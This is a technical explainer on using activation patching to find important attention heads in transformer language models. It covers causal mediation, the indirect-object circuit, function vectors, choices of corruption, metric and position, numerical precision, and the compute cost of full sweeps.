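# Selecting attention heads by activation patching, and what it costs in large transformers

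## Attention heads and what activation patching measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs a language model on one prompt, copies a vector the model computed along the way, pastes it into a run on a different prompt, and measures how much the answer changes. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers patch many kinds of component, and often choose attention heads because they are the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use, has 144 heads, while fairly small recent models have over a thousand.

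### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model does this differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts that total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

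A layer has two kinds of component. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. The attention heads bring in information from other positions, though only from earlier ones. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the whole update at a position as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the MLP's output and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer. (In many models the MLP takes the heads' output as part of its input, but the sum has the same form.) For patching, the useful thing about this formula is that each head has a term of its own. An experimenter can swap one term and leave the rest alone.

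To produce its term, a head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key, which gives a set of attention weights that sum to one, and then takes the weighted average of the values:

$$z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The result $z$ is short. In Llama 3.1-8B it has 128 numbers, while the residual stream has 4,096. A matrix called the output projection brings it up to full width, so that $a_{\ell j} = z_{\ell j} W^O_{\ell j}$. The original 2017 description of the transformer instead joins the short vectors of all the heads end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. As Todd and colleagues spell out, cutting that matrix into one block per head gives identical numbers.

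### Where to patch a head, and what grouped-query attention changes

Researchers usually patch $z$, before the output projection. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) does this in three small language models, and *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) does it in a vision-language model. Since the projection matrix is the same in every run, replacing $z$ has exactly the same effect as replacing $a$.

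There is a complication in newer models. In the original design every head has its own queries, keys and values. *GQA* (2023) introduced grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads of a layer into groups and gives each group a single key head and a single value head to share. The reason is memory. A model that is generating text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, and fewer key and value heads mean a smaller cache and less data to load for each new token. *HydraHead* (2026) describes this as the predominant design in modern large models. Wessel's three models all use it:

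| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Query heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 26 | 8 | 4 | 208 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 36 | 32 | 8 | 1,152 |

Each query head still has its own $z$, so outputs can be patched one head at a time. Patching a key or value affects every query head that shares it, which is four heads in Llama 3.1-8B. For this reason, *Weight Patching* (2026), which replaces parts of a model's weights instead of its activations, leaves the shared key and value weights out of its single-head tests.

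When query heads share keys, one head can be patched separately by giving it its own copy. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* recomputes a single head's attention scores with keys from the other run, while the other three heads that share those keys keep the original ones. TransformerLens, the software library that Wessel used, makes a separate copy of the key and value weights for every query head. Someone who only wants to know which heads matter can patch head outputs instead, which doesn't require separate copies. "Number of heads" without a qualifier nearly always means query heads.

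### One patch in three runs

Two prompts that Lincroft and colleagues use are "The Eiffel Tower is in", which should lead to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". By convention, the Eiffel Tower prompt is called clean and the Colosseum prompt corrupted. "Corrupted" means only that the prompt lacks the information that leads to "Paris". The experiment also needs a metric, a single number computed from the output. A common choice is a logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome".

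1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the clean prompt and store the heads' outputs.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on the corrupted prompt, change nothing, and record the metric.
3. **Patched run.** Run the corrupted prompt again, but when the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite its output with the stored one. Let all later layers recompute from there, and record the metric.

The head's indirect effect is the difference between the patched run and the corrupted run:

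$$\text{IE}(\ell, j) = M\big(x_{\text{corr}} \mid a_{\ell j} := a_{\ell j}(x_{\text{clean}})\big) - M(x_{\text{corr}})$$

Here $M$ is the metric and $:=$ marks the replacement. Suppose the metric is $-4$ on the corrupted prompt and $+4$ on the clean one. If patching one head raises the metric on the corrupted prompt to $-1$, that head has an indirect effect of 3, out of a total effect of 8 from changing the whole prompt. If the metric stays at $-4$, the effect is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a patched output typically falls between the outputs for the two unpatched prompts.

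The effect is called "indirect" because the change of prompt affects the answer through the head. The head itself may act on the answer directly or through later layers, and the measurement includes both. A head can therefore score highly even if it only supplies information to another head in a later layer.

Averaging over many prompts gives the average indirect effect, the usual score for ranking heads. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one, and measure how much the answer gets worse. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things.

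### Why this is causal evidence

The corrupted run and the patched run use the same weights and prompt. They differ only in one inserted vector, so any difference in the metric must come from that vector.

Attention weights do not measure a head's effect on the output, although they are much easier to obtain than patching results. A high weight shows which position a head drew on, but not what the value vector at that position contained or whether any later layer used the result. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the experiments that persuaded researchers not to infer importance from attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) often saw little change when they removed tokens with high attention, while removing tokens with low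 attention sometimes ruined the output. Michel and colleagues compared whole heads and found that those with the highest average weights were not necessarily the ones that mattered for the task.

A patching result is limited by its dependence on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of one prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and another about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them can find the components that deal with Merkel as opposed to Biden. It cannot find a component that establishes that the answer should be a country, because that component's output is the same on both prompts and swapping it changes nothing. An indirect effect of zero therefore means that the head does not carry the difference between the two prompts, though the model might still fail without that head.

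### Where the method came from

The definition is older than the transformer. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a conference paper from 2001 that went online later, discusses a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin may have its own effect on the disease. How much of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin? Pearl's answer is to withhold the drug but give each patient the amount of aspirin that they would have taken had they been on it:

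$$\text{NIE} = E(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

Here $Y$ is recovery, $x$ and $x^*$ are treatment and no treatment, and $Z_x$ is the aspirin intake under treatment. If $x^*$ is instead the corrupted prompt, $x$ the clean prompt, $Z$ the head's output and $Y$ the metric, this is the patching formula. In medicine the quantity is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that this difficulty doesn't arise with a network, because anyone can rerun it under any intervention.

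Vig and colleagues brought the analysis to language models to study gender bias. One of their prompts was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the candidate continuations. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the resulting shift in probabilities passed through each head. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. Unlike the patch described above, their intervention replaced a head's attention weights and not its output, so a head whose weights stayed the same while its values changed would have scored zero.

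Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the three-run layout, which they called causal tracing. They corrupted a run by adding random noise to the tokens that named the subject of a fact, such as "The Space Needle", and then restored one internal state at a time to see whether the model would again predict "Seattle". Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the best single state recovered 8.7 points. They tested attention by layer, not by head. At the last token of the subject, restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6 points, against 6.6 for MLP outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, so a component's measured importance depends a good deal on where in the prompt one patches.

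### The indirect-object task

Much of the later work on heads uses a task from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has to supply the next word of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same task and model, probably because it counts an answer as correct only when "Mary" beats every other token, while Wang and colleagues' figure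 counts every case where "Mary" beats "John".

Corrupted prompts for this task are easy to make. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Putting three unrelated names into the sentence leaves it with no right answer.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and heads called name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Two heads in the last layers make the right answer less likely, so removing their normal output raises the metric. Most of the tracing used path patching, a narrower version of activation patching in which the altered output reaches only certain later components.

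Disabling all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of this work took over. Scoring heads one at a time can therefore be misleading, since a head can be central to how the model ordinarily solves a task and still show a modest effect when removed.

### Why people select heads

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how the model works. That kind of circuit analysis starts with a list of heads, and one then has to find out what each head does and which others it depends on. Other researchers want to change what a model does. Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of a few selected heads into what they call a function vector, and adding it to the model's activations could make the model perform a task without any examples in the prompt. Kadem and Zheng describe work that suppresses toxic output by intervening on selected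 heads. The choice of heads matters for such interventions. Wessel copied the outputs of 16 of Gemma 2-2B's 208 heads from a prompt with ten worked examples into a prompt with none, and accuracy on one abstract pattern rose from 1% to 56%. With randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, accuracy stayed below 1%.

Pruning, by contrast, requires finding the heads a model can do without. Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little.

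Missing a head probably matters most in auditing, which means checking a model for something unwanted, as Vig and colleagues did with gender bias. A function vector may work well enough without a few useful heads, but an auditor who misses a head that carries the bias will understate how biased the model is.

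## Scoring every head: the procedure and the choices in it

A single patch measures the effect of one head on one pair of prompts. To select heads, an experimenter repeats the patch for every head, averages each head's effect over many prompts and ranks the heads. Many papers use the procedure that Todd and colleagues designed for function vectors. Some of its settings differ from what methodological papers recommend, so it is also a useful example of how each setting affects the ranking.

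### The function-vector procedure

Each few-shot prompt contains worked examples of a task followed by an unanswered question. A shortened prompt for antonyms might be "big → small, fast → slow, wet →", from which the model has to infer the next word, "dry". Todd and colleagues used ten examples per prompt and kept only prompts for which the model ranked the right answer first. To corrupt a prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples, as in "big → slow, fast → small, wet →". This keeps the question-and-answer format, but the examples no longer share a rule.

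For each task $t$ they ran a set $P_t$ of 100 clean prompts and stored every head's output at the final token, where the model predicts the answer. Averaging gives one mean vector per head and task:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Then they ran a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, overwrote one head's final-token output with its mean, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose. They call this gain the causal indirect effect (CIE):

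$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$, or to its first token if the answer has several. The head's final score is the average indirect effect (AIE), which averages over the corrupted prompts $\tilde P_t$ of each task and then over the set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$:

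$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\text{mean}}\;\; \underset{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}{\text{mean}}\;\; \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

They used 25 corrupted prompts per task. For GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, 18 tasks qualified, because they required the model to do better with ten examples than it would by always giving the most common answer. As a loop:

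```
for each task t:
    P = 100 clean ten-shot prompts that the model answers correctly
    for each head (l, j):
        mean[t, l, j] = average final-token output of (l, j) over P
    for each of 25 prompts q with shuffled answers:
        base = probability of the right answer to q
        for each head (l, j):
            run q with the final-token output of (l, j) set to mean[t, l, j]
            gain[t, q, l, j] = probability of the right answer - base
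for each head (l, j):
    AIE[l, j] = average of gain over prompts, then over tasks
sort the heads by AIE
```

The patched run in the innermost loop happens 201,600 times for GPT-J.

The two averages affect which heads score highest. The 100 clean prompts end in different questions, so a head's mean output contains very little information about any one of them. A head that carries the specific answer "dry" to the final token should therefore score low, while a head that carries something like "give the opposite" can score high. Patching from one clean prompt with the same question would pick up both kinds. Averaging over tasks also favours general heads. A head that adds 18 percentage points on one of the 18 tasks and nothing on the others gets an AIE of 1 point, the same as a head that adds 1 point on every task. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues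 (2026) wanted vectors for particular relations in images, such as "above" and "left of", so they computed the AIE and selected heads separately for each relation.

In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept the 10 highest-scoring heads out of 448. Most of these are in early-middle layers, and at the final token they attend mainly to the answers in the worked examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' mean outputs on that task:

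$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. To test it, they added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the final token, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks before and after adding the vector:

| Model | Heads | Heads kept | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
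| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they roughly measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores, rather than ordinary accuracy. Including the other questions changed the results little. For comparison, Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's whole residual stream at a layer and added that average instead. This scored 79.5% with shuffled examples, which is fairly good, but only 9.5% with no examples. Selecting heads evidently removes a lot of material that interferes with the task.

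### Direction, and heads that combine by AND or OR

Todd and colleagues patch clean values into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether a head's clean output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They use "noising" for the reverse, patching corrupted values into a clean run, which tests whether the head's clean output is necessary for keeping the behaviour.

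Suppose that two heads, A and B, each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the metric is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The metric depends on the heads in one of two ways. Under AND, the model needs both heads to output 1. Under OR, either is enough. Patching A alone gives:

| | Denoising (A goes from 0 to 1, B stays 0) | Noising (A goes from 1 to 0, B stays 1) |
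|---|---|---|
| A AND B | metric stays 0, effect 0 | metric falls from 1 to 0, effect −1 |
| A OR B | metric rises from 0 to 1, effect +1 | metric stays 1, effect 0 |

Patching B alone gives the same numbers. A denoising sweep therefore scores both heads of an AND pair at zero, and a noising sweep scores both heads of an OR pair at zero, although the model needs at least one head of each pair to do the task. When the contributions of A and B are additive, either sweep detects both heads.

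Real models contain both arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda give backup heads as an example of OR, since either the original head or its backup can do the job. AND arises when a component needs two inputs, which they illustrate with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone does not recover the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone recovers it fully, because the neuron's clean value was computed from clean inputs. Denoising thus tends to favour components late in a chain over the ones that supply their inputs.

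The function-vector procedure can miss a head that only works together with a partner. Patching the selected heads jointly will not reveal the omission, because neither partner is among them. A noising sweep will, and the heads worth examining are those that rank high in one direction and near zero in the other. If patching two such heads together has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, the heads depend on each other (in denoising) or stand in for each other (in noising). *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes using both directions systematically, by finding a circuit in each and combining the two.

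### The replacement value and the corrupted prompt

In noising, the experimenter must choose a replacement for the head's normal output. Zero is the simplest option, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. Some heads may add much the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may rely on it. Setting such a head to zero can damage the answer even though the head carries no information about the task. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset keeps the constant part, so a head that looks important under zero ablation but unimportant under mean ablation probably matters only for its constant output. However, the average may be a vector that no actual prompt produces, so *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers the head's output on another prompt.

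In denoising the inserted value comes from clean prompts, and the question is how to corrupt the run that receives it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two common methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. One method adds large random noise to the vector of the second "John", as Meng and colleagues did with the subjects of facts. The other replaces that "John" with "Mary", which leaves a normal sentence with a different answer. Over 500 prompts, they patched each head at all positions and counted it as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. They then checked the detections against the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had worked out by hand:

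| Corruption | Metric | Name movers | Duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Negative name movers | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Swapped name | Probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

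(Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and negative name movers make the right answer less likely.)

Zhang and Nanda argue against using noise because it breaks the model's normal workings, although by the counts alone it does about as well as swapping. Head 10 in the first layer, a duplicate-token head, helps with the task on ordinary prompts, but with noise it appeared to harm performance, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. On clean prompts, the name movers give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. Swapping a name keeps that pattern with the two names exchanged, whereas noise splits attention between the names, 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads' values, the logit difference recovered completely after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery)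 but only about halfway after noise (0.49).

They describe this evidence as tentative, and it comes from one task in a small model. But the symptoms are easy to check for. Attention patterns in the corrupted run look unlike those on any normal prompt, and some heads appear to hurt performance when there is other evidence that they help. Noise can also be too weak. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model may still produce the right answer with noise just below the level Meng and colleagues used. This is easy to detect because the metric on the corrupted run will be close to its clean value, leaving little for a patch to restore.

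All four rows of the table miss at least two of the three name movers because the corrupted word was the second "John". When Zhang and Nanda instead changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost every combination of method and metric found all three. The results differ because changing the second "John" changes which person is the indirect object, while changing the first two names changes the names themselves. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several corruptions. If the list of heads changes a great deal between them, each list applies to a narrower question than the experimenter had in mind.

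Few-shot prompts need a corruption that removes the task, and shuffling doesn't always do that. GPT-J still answered 39.1% of questions correctly on the six tasks with shuffled examples. Some tasks are easy to guess from the questions and the set of possible answers. Fu and colleagues chose their corruption more carefully. Each corrupted prompt in their synthetic dataset had four examples, one for each of the four relations, so that the examples did not favor any one relation.

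The clean prompt may also supply more than the experimenter intends. Wessel checks for this with a second donor prompt that follows the same rule in entirely different words. If patching from it works as well as patching from the clean prompt, the heads carry the rule. If it doesn't, at least part of the original effect came from particular words.

### Metric

Todd and colleagues measure the gain in the probability of the right answer. Both methodological papers advise against this and recommend the logit difference.

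Their main objection is that the same contribution from a head raises the right answer's probability by very different amounts depending on the starting probability. If a head raises the answer's logit by 2 and the other logits don't change, a starting probability of 0.1% rises to 0.7%, 30% rises to 76%, and 95% rises to 99%. An average of these gains mostly reflects prompts where the starting probability was neither very low nor very high. In the function-vector procedure, this gives extra weight to tasks that the model partly solves despite the shuffling, and very little to tasks where the right answer's probability is very low or already high.

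Probability can also hide heads that make the answer less likely, because it cannot fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with swapped names, the probability of the original answer on corrupted prompts averaged 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was a fall of 0.027. Head 10 in layer 11, one of the two negative name movers, scored −0.022 and so was not detected. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the starting probability was 0.0005, and neither negative name mover was detectable by probability, though both were still detectable by logit difference. An experimenter can anticipate this problem before starting the sweep by checking whether the answer's probability on the corrupted run is near zero.

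Log probability avoids the problem near zero, but it barely rises once the right answer has a probability near one, even if that answer's logit keeps growing. It also rises when a head raises the logits of every name in the sentence, including the wrong one. The logit difference cancels out this effect. It is also close to a sum of the individual heads' contributions, so a head's effect on it depends less on the other heads.

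The logit difference can still mislead. If it is −4 on the corrupted prompt and +4 on the clean one, a patch that damages the model so badly that it prefers neither name brings the difference to 0, which looks like restoring half the performance. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest recording the two logits separately. A useful patch raises the right answer's logit, whereas a destructive one changes the difference mostly by lowering the wrong answer's logit.

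Accuracy and other yes-or-no metrics are the riskiest for ranking heads. Several heads usually contribute to an answer, but these metrics give all the credit to the one that happens to tip the result. *Ghost Heads Across Training* provides recent evidence of something similar. It follows OLMo-3-7B, an open model, through training and scores components both by whether a patch recovers the model's top answer and by how it changes the output distribution. The two scores agree for most components, but a few heads, which the paper calls ghost heads, score high on the first and near zero on the second. Computing a second metric takes very little computation compared with running the model, so there is little reason not to compute both.

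Despite this advice, most papers that build function vectors still use probability. A logit difference needs a specific wrong answer to subtract, and a prompt with shuffled examples doesn't supply an obvious one. Using probability probably does limited harm when the aim is to find the top few heads that promote an answer, since it mainly misses heads that suppress the answer. Finding those heads as well requires a different metric.

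### Token position

Each head produces an output at every token, but the procedure replaces only the output at the final token. This makes it easy to average over prompts of different lengths, because every prompt has a final token. Patching at all positions, as Zhang and Nanda did, requires pairs of prompts whose tokens line up.

The disadvantage of patching only at the final token is that heads active earlier in the prompt score zero. In the indirect-object task, the duplicate-token head mentioned above is active at the second "John", several words before the end. A final-token sweep would miss it but still find the name movers, which are active at the end.

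Few-shot prompts also involve heads that the standard sweep cannot detect, even though the function vector depends on them. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of processing. In lower layers, the worked examples take in information from the examples before them, and in middle layers the function-vector heads collect the results at the final token. The earlier stage matters most when some examples are ambiguous. "Let → let" could be the past tense or plain copying, and information from the other examples helps direct the function-vector heads' attention to the examples that show which task is meant. The sweep cannot detect the heads responsible for the earlier stage because they move information between examples.

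A third option is to patch at specific positions. Wessel's circuit has several stages, and each head receives its patch only at the position where its stage operates. This gives the cleanest result if the experimenter already knows the positions. Otherwise, it is safer to start with a sweep over all positions. Any head that scores well in that sweep but not at the final token acts at another position.

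### Total and direct effects

Because all later layers recompute after a patch, the score is a total effect. The alternative is to hold every later head at the output it had before the patch, so that the patched head can no longer act through them:

$$\text{DE}(\ell,j) = M\big(x_{\text{corr}} \mid a_{\ell j} := a_{\ell j}(x_{\text{clean}}),\; a_{\ell' j'} := a_{\ell' j'}(x_{\text{corr}}) \text{ for all } \ell' > \ell\big) - M(x_{\text{corr}})$$

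Whether to freeze the MLPs too is a further decision. If they recompute, the result includes effects that pass through them.

Suppose patching a head raises the metric by 3 when everything recomputes but by only 0.5 when later heads are frozen. Most of its effect then runs through other heads, and a ranking by direct effect would place it far below a head that writes the answer directly. Such a ranking would be a poor way to find function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues found that adding a function vector in the last layers does almost nothing, so its effect must depend on processing by the layers that follow. The heads that produce it would probably have small direct effects, at least if the MLPs were frozen as well.

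The direct effect is more useful in noising, where backup heads can hide an important head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which later components compensated for about 70% of the loss when an earlier one was disrupted. At that rate, a head that contributes 1 to the logit difference would show a total effect of only 0.3. Freezing later heads stops them from compensating, so the measured effect is the full 1. They consider the remaining 0.3 usually large enough to notice, though the head may rank below several less important heads that have no backup.

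Comparing the total and direct effects of the leading heads shows whether later heads pass the signal on (the total effect is much larger) or compensate for it (the total effect is much smaller). Path patching can then identify the later heads involved.

### Numerical precision

Large models usually run in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, where answer logits often fall, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If patching one head should give a logit of 20.03 and patching another 20.05, both round to 20.0 and the heads tie. Averaging over prompts separates some ties, but heads with small effects are still hard to rank.

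Rounding also depends on how many prompts the computer processes together, because the batch size changes the order in which it adds numbers. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) measured this effect on the scores that Qwen3-4B gives to multiple-choice options. Processing eight questions together instead of one at a time changed scores by a median of 0.25 and by up to 1.75, although repeating either run exactly gave identical results. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that in a Gemma model, changing the batch size altered internal activations slightly more than switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers did. These errors had no consistent direction, so each batch size acts like a different sample of random noise.

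Neither paper includes head-patching experiments, but the consequences for a sweep are fairly clear. Numerical errors in the patched runs can change the ranking of heads, particularly if some heads run in a full batch and others in a smaller one left over at the end. An error in the unpatched run doesn't change the ranking, because it shifts every head's score on that prompt by the same amount. Exact ties between many heads are a sign of numerical error, and so is a ranking that changes with the batch size. A direct test is to patch a head with its own output from the corrupted run. The true effect is zero, so any other result is numerical noise, and differences between heads smaller than that noise are not meaningful.

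The final conversion to logits seems to be the step most sensitive to low precision. In *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026), running the small model Pythia-70M in bf16 raised its prediction error from 4.55 to 6.68 nats, and the conversion to logits caused 1.7 nats of that 2.1-nat increase. Keeping the weights in bf16 but doing the arithmetic in 32 bits brought the error back to 4.56. Larger models may be less sensitive, but computing at least the logits and the metric in 32 bits is a precaution that adds little compute.

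Imprecise scores are unlikely to change which heads rank highest. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) report in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that most heads' AIE scores cluster at zero, with a few far above. Precision matters mainly for heads near the cut-off.

### How far the result depends on the format of the prompt

Even with all these settings fixed, a sweep describes the model's behaviour on only one style of prompt. Opiełka and colleagues tested how much the style matters by writing seven concepts, such as antonyms and past tenses, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran the function-vector procedure on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 50 prompts for each concept in each format, and averaged the AIE over all formats.

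Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same type of format were very similar even for different concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B (1 means an identical direction). The vectors also had different effects when Opiełka and colleagues added antonym vectors to a prompt in which Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to the word "salty". The vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

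The heads were more stable across formats than the vectors. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, they still found the same function-vector heads. The same heads therefore seem to convey the concept in each format, but their outputs mix it with details of the format. This is reassuring for someone who only wants a list of heads. Someone who wants to use the vector should extract it from prompts like those it will be applied to, or choose heads by a different criterion, as Opiełka and colleagues also did.

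A bigger change of format does change which heads score highest. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, replaced the worked examples with a written instruction, such as one to map a country to its capital. Without examples to shuffle, they used three other kinds of corrupted prompt: random text to which the model assigns about the same probability as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. The top heads differed little between these, although instructions for other tasks gave somewhat different results from the other two. They suggest this is because such instructions still present a task, so the comparison isolates which task it is.

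Davidson and colleagues then compared the 20 highest-scoring heads for instructions with the 20 highest-scoring for examples. The lists shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so chance doesn't explain the overlap, but most of the heads differ. Part of the difference could be noise. Scores for instructions were lower and less concentrated in a few heads, so it is less certain which heads belong in the top 20, and they ran each setting only once.

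Another of their experiments suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. They selected heads with one type of prompt, either instructions or worked examples, and built vectors from those heads' average outputs on the other type. In both cases, these mixed vectors worked less well than the normal ones. The loss was mostly smaller when the heads were selected with instructions and their outputs came from worked examples than the other way round. Heads selected with examples are therefore a poor substitute for a sweep on instructions. This matters for anyone who scores heads on few-shot prompts and then draws conclusions about a chat model that people mostly use by giving it instructions.

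## What a full sweep costs, and how the cost grows with the model

The function-vector procedure needs 201,600 patched runs for GPT-J, which is a small model by current standards. The time a sweep takes depends on the number of runs and the amount of arithmetic in each. An experimenter can estimate both in advance, and both increase with the size of the model.

### Passes and operations

A sweep over $H$ heads and $P$ corrupted prompts takes one forward pass per head per prompt. It also takes one unpatched pass for each corrupted prompt and one for each clean prompt:

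$$n = HP + P + P_{\text{clean}}$$

The unpatched passes hardly matter. For GPT-J they come to 450 corrupted and 1,800 clean runs, about 1% of the total.

One pass over $T$ tokens takes about $2NT$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Nearly all of these operations come from multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) breaks this down for a standard layer with a residual stream of width $d$. Per token, the queries, keys and values take $6d^2$ operations and the output projection takes $2d^2$. The MLP brings the total to $24d^2$, twice the layer's $12d^2$ weights.

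Comparing queries with keys and averaging the values adds another $4Td$ operations per token. This becomes as large as the rest only when the prompt has about $6d$ tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B, where $d$ is 8,192, that is about 49,000 tokens. With a 200-token prompt it adds 0.4%, so for ordinary prompts the cost of a sweep is

$$C \approx 2NT \times HP$$

The table applies this to 200 prompts of 200 tokens each. The times are based on an assumed GPU speed of $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, about 40% of the nominal 16-bit speed of an Nvidia H100.

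| Model | Parameters | Heads | Patched passes | Operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 144 | 28,800 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 seconds |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 448 | 89,600 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 9 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 1,024 | 204,800 | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 27 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 5,120 | 1,024,000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 20 hours |

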